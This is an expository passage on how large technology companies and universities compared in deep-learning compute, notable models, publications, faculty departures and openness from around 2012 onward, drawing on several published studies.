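Some companies built hardware well beyond what a typical university group had. Baidu's supercomputer for deep learning, Minwa, had 36 servers with four GPUs each and a peak speed of about 0.6 petaFLOP per second. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reports that 32 of Minwa's GPUs trained a network to a given accuracy 24.7 times as fast as one. If all 144 GPUs had run at a third of their peak speed, which is optimistic, Minwa would have trained AlexNet in about 40 minutes and VGG in about 12 hours.

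Ren Wu, who led the project, told NVIDIA in 2014 that he wanted to train ten times faster or train models ten times bigger. At Baidu he and his colleagues used the extra capacity mainly to show the network more versions of each picture, which they made by altering colours, darkening edges and imitating lens distortion. They also trained some networks on larger images. The error rate was 7.42% with 512-pixel images and 7.96% with 256-pixel images, and averaging the two networks lowered it to 6.97%. A combination of six networks reached 4.58% on the ImageNet test, which would have been a record.

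Baidu's 4.58% result did not stand, because the contest's organisers found in 2015 that its team had used multiple accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week. They barred the team for a year. Someone who can test many versions of a program can pick the one that happens to suit the test pictures, so the result is not a reliable measure of what Minwa achieved. The measurements of Minwa's speed don't depend on the contest.

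Facebook announced its own server, Big Sur, in December 2015, too late to have had much influence on the models of 2012 to 2015. It had room for eight GPUs, and Facebook made the design public.

Google went further and designed a chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It had considered special hardware since 2006, but the few suitable programs could run virtually free on spare capacity in its data centres. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks for speech recognition would force it to double its data centres. Engineers designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, and it went into service in 2015. On Google's own programs, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary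 processors of the time.

But this TPU was for inference, which means running finished models for users. It worked mostly with 8-bit whole numbers, while almost all training needed floating-point numbers. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training, as universities did, so the first TPU cannot explain any growth in training compute before 2016. It does show that having hundreds of millions of users gave a company a commercial reason to invest in neural network hardware, which no university had.

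### Whether the takeover caused the growth

The faster growth began before the purchases, which is evidence, though not decisive, that they didn't cause it. Companies were already funding deep learning through internships and joint projects before 2013, and 20 models are too few to show a moderate acceleration after the purchases. Growth might also have slowed without them.

A better argument is that more money would not have bought much larger useful runs at the time. OpenAI estimates that the big results of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, and says that spreading the data over more chips brought diminishing returns. Baidu's engineers tested their software for exchanging data between GPUs on up to 128 of them, but usually trained on 8 or 16 because the batches of recordings had to stay fairly small for the best results. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that until about 2018 experiments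 were small compared with the computing power available, and that researchers scaled up quickly once they saw that larger runs worked. On this account, knowledge of how to use many chips together was scarce, and companies had an advantage there too, more because of their engineers than because of the price of the chips.

Some of the most influential work of the period needed very little computation. OpenAI estimates that generative adversarial networks (2014), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, took less than about 520 PF. It estimates about 1,600 PF for the first version of attention (also 2014), a method that lets a translation program look back at the relevant words of the original sentence, and below 60 PF for Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting the weights. University researchers played a leading part in all three, and two graphics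 cards could have trained any of them in under three weeks.

The same goes for DeepMind's Atari player, the program that made Google want to buy the company. OpenAI estimates that its training took 2.3 PF, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's. One of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet could have done that arithmetic in little more than an hour, not counting the time to run the games. For the work he was selling, Hassabis did not yet need more computing power than a start-up could buy, though he may have wanted it. AlphaGo, which came less than two years after the sale, is the first project in these data that plausibly needed an owner like Google.

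## What counts of models, papers and careers show

Several research groups have compared companies and universities across the whole field by counting hundreds or thousands of models, papers or professors and sorting them by employer. Most of these counts run to 2018 or later, and nearly all show much bigger changes after 2015 than before.

### Models

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of 650 notable models, each of which set a record, was historically important or came from one of the most cited 10% of AI publications of its time. They ranked models by training compute against others from the same period and examined who had made the top quarter. University laboratories made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams have dominated since 2017 and made about 81%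 in 2022. Joint teams have made about 20% since 2012, up from less than 10% in the early 2000s.

So universities were still ahead in large models when Google bought DNNresearch, but the 65% is a rough figure. Even the current, larger version of the dataset has only about 30 notable models a year for 2014 and 2015. The top quarter is therefore seven or eight models, and reclassifying one changes the share by about 13 percentage points. The result also depends on classifying models by where their authors worked at the time. AlexNet therefore counts as a university model, although its three authors sold their company to Google within months. Google's purchase of DeepMind did not change the balance, because DeepMind was already a company.

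Companies also overtook universities in producing record-setting models. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined 173 language and vision models that had set records and received at least 1,000 citations. Universities produced most of those from around 2012. Of those from 2022, companies produced 25 and universities two. Models from 2022 had little time to collect 1,000 citations, which probably favoured those publicised by big companies, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

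The gap had not closed by 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for that year, of which companies made 87, or 91.6%. Joint teams made five, universities one and other organisations two. The figures come from Epoch AI's hand-picked dataset, which Stanford HAI warns is not a census. They cover all notable models, not just the largest quarter, so they are not directly comparable with the 10% above.

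### Papers

Companies might have published more AI papers after 2012 even without deep learning, because computer science was growing. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to separate the effect of deep learning from that growth, using 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had hardly affected, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

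Their method, generalised synthetic control, uses the 47 conferences to predict what would have happened at the ten. If AlexNet had changed nothing, the number of papers from a given group, such as large technology firms, at conference i in year t would be

Yᵢₜ = βxᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the total number of papers at the conference, and fₜ represents trends across computer science, which the method estimates from the 47 other conferences. It then uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate λᵢ, which measures how closely that conference followed the trends. The constants αᵢ and ηₜ account for lasting differences between conferences and for differences between years, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The equation is then used to predict the number of papers from 2012 onward, and the effect is the actual number minus the prediction.

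Ahmed and Wahed did this twice. First they counted a paper in full for every group with at least one author on it. Then they divided each paper among its authors and their employers. The table gives the average effect per AI conference per year:

| Group | Papers counted in full | Papers divided |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
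| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear effect | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear effect | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The gains for companies and elite universities overlap because many of the extra papers were joint work. Companies published about 41 more papers with universities and eight more on their own. About 26 of the extra joint papers involved a top-50 university, and four involved one ranked 301 to 500. On these figures, lower-ranked universities lost ground to both companies and elite universities.

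Very little of this happened between 2012 and 2015. For the large technology firms, the effect was small until 2014 and much larger from 2016, reaching about 180 papers per conference in 2019. That year accounts for roughly half of the eight-year total.

The method works only if nobody saw the change coming and the other 47 conferences were unaffected by it. To test the first condition, Ahmed and Wahed treated 2009 as the date of the change and found no effect before 2012. They also treated software engineering as if it were AI and again found no effect. The second condition is less secure. If firms moved researchers from other subjects into AI, their papers in those subjects would fall, making the prediction for AI too low and the estimated effect too large. Ahmed and Wahed admit this problem for the later years but reply that firms were publishing less research in general. A shift of staff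 into AI could be one reason for that decline.

They attribute the split to a compute divide, a gap in computing resources between large firms and lower-ranked universities. This cause is harder to establish, because their method measures the combined effect of everything that changed in AI after 2012, including salaries and data. They also show that company papers rose along with OpenAI's estimates of training compute, but those estimates give one number per year for the whole field, so anything else that grew in AI over the same years would fit as well. In abstracts from one conference between 2012 and 2018, they found that large firms and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often than lower-ranked universities, which wrote more about older methods. This difference could come from a shortage of GPUs or of people who knew deep learning.

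Besiroglu and colleagues measured the divide more directly, using the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. On average, teams with company authors had about five times the computing speed of other teams. About 30% of them had better equipment than the best university teams, but some had no more than a typical university group. These papers date from 2021, though, when the largest training runs were thousands of times bigger than those of 2015.

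### Professors and their students

Gofman and Jin (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities. They found that 149 took company jobs and 62 founded start-ups between 2004 and 2018, a total of 211. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018.

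The total is probably too low. When Gofman and Jin checked four universities, their search had found 71% of the AI professors there. The total also leaves out students and anyone outside North America. Hinton is the only one of DNNresearch's three founders who could have qualified, and none of the researchers Google hired from Oxford could have.

"Left" is also slightly misleading, since 70 of the 211 kept a university post. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), many of the top company laboratories let established academics stay at their universities part-time in the years before ChatGPT, so they could keep teaching and training graduate students. Hinton and LeCun both had such arrangements.

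The professors who left were increasingly prominent. At universities that lost someone, the departing professors accounted for about 5% of all citations to the university's AI professors between 2005 and 2011, and for almost 19% in 2018. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) found a similar shift in 14,686 papers from five computer vision conferences. Among the top 100 authors, ranked by their position in the network of co-authors, the share with a company affiliation rose from 20% in 2010 to nearly 60% in 2019. Among all authors, the share working only for companies rose from 7% to 17%.

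Gofman and Jin then examined whether these departures harmed students. Their sample was 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. For each university and year, they compared the share of AI professors who had recently left with the number of graduates who became founders. They allowed for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all universities in a given year. A fairly large rise (one standard deviation) in departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation went with about 5% fewer founders. Those who did found companies raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding.

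Professors' departures one to three years before students graduated had little or no effect on how many of those students became founders. So the departures mostly hurt students who enrolled after the professors had left, rather than the professors' own students.

The link is causal only if nothing else at those universities both drove professors out and discouraged AI founders. Gofman and Jin make a decent case that nothing else did. Start-ups in other areas of information technology did not decline at the same universities, which also continued to attract doctoral students with prestigious fellowships. Graduates may have taken well-paid company jobs instead of founding start-ups, but it is hard to see why that effect would take four to six years to appear.

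The dates limit how far the result applies to Google, Facebook and Baidu. The last students in the sample graduated in 2018, so the relevant departures took place between 2004 and 2014. Hinton's move in 2013 could have affected only the last two years of graduates. The average university also produced fewer than one AI founder a year, so a 5% drop is a small number of people.

### Whether companies narrowed the field

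Critics worry that the companies' role made AI research less varied. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) used software to sort the abstracts of AI preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) into several hundred topics. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how far apart the topics were. Papers with company authors were less varied than the rest on every measure. They focused more on language, vision, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning, and less on health and the ethics of AI.

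However, the variety of research in the field as a whole increased strongly after 2012 on most of the measures and levelled off only from 2017. If companies narrowed AI research, they did so after the years of the purchases. The evidence that companies do narrower research than universities is also weaker than it first appears. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, allowing for how much each published, and found that companies were clearly narrower in only five of 18 versions of the test. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

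Kotseruba and colleagues found no narrowing of research topics in computer vision. Topics rose and fell similarly in university papers and in papers with company authors. But few papers came from companies alone, so they mostly compared universities with joint teams, which makes a difference harder to detect. They also used only 20 broad topics.

The same problem arises in judging whether university researchers have adopted company habits. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) compared how researchers handled papers and code. Purely academic work was still the most common and differed clearly from work with company authors. Joint teams leaned towards company practice and were more successful with their papers and code. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether one counts joint teams as university research with company support or as company research with academic participants.

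Liang and colleagues are more positive about the division of labour. Papers published by company teams in 2015 were 74% more likely to be among the most cited than those by university teams. University papers were more novel, judging by how unusual their combinations of references were. They conclude that AI needs both company and university research. Their conclusion is reasonable, but an unusual combination of references does not make an idea good, and citations partly reflect how well known the authors' employer is.

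### Openness

In 2015 companies gave a good answer to the other worry, that outsiders cannot check what they build, by releasing some of their software. Facebook released its deep learning modules for Torch in January, including fast code for GPUs, and Google released TensorFlow, the successor to DistBelief, in November. A student could now use much the same software as a Google engineer. But the first public version of TensorFlow ran on only one machine, so it did not let anyone train a model across a data centre.

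Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies benefit from releasing free software, because outsiders test and improve it and new recruits already know how to use it. The code was useful regardless of the companies' motives. Kotseruba and colleagues found that computer vision papers with company authors came with code about as often as university papers did.

Besiroglu and colleagues are more concerned about large models. They argue that researchers who cannot train such models will have less influence on how the models develop and less chance to examine them critically. Releasing a finished model helps these researchers. By 2021, about 3% of NeurIPS papers studied or used BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Companies were open with their research in 2015, but they could stop releasing things whenever they chose, and many have. In 2020 about as many notable models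 came with open training code as without it, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models.

### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of companies' share of AI research depend on what is counted. Kotseruba and colleagues mention an analysis of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, that found company authors on only 22.2% of papers in 2019. People who doubt that companies took over AI research can cite that figure, but Kotseruba and colleagues also mention a count of 45% for ICML in 2018. Companies did not lose half of their presence in a year, so the two analysts probably counted differently. The preprints that Klinger and colleagues studied show how much the method can matter. Companies made up about 10% of the organisations listed on AI papers, but just 15 companies contributed to about 25% of the papers between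 2015 and 2019.

Even 45% is far below the companies' share of large models. A paper on a small improvement counts as much as one on AlphaGo, and researchers with a few GPUs can write it. Only a few laboratories could pay for the largest training runs of the late 2010s. Universities could therefore keep writing most of the papers after they had stopped making most of the large models.

The measures also changed at different times. Hinton, LeCun and Ng had all joined companies by mid-2014. Company papers increased sharply from about 2016, company teams became dominant in large models in 2017, and departures of professors peaked in 2017 and 2018. A few leading researchers therefore moved three or four years before the model counts changed, while most of the professors who left did so around the time of that change or later. Part of the delay may come from part-time posts, because some company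 researchers' work was still counted as university or joint work. A more important reason is probably that until about 2015 a laboratory did not need a company's budget to train one of the largest models.
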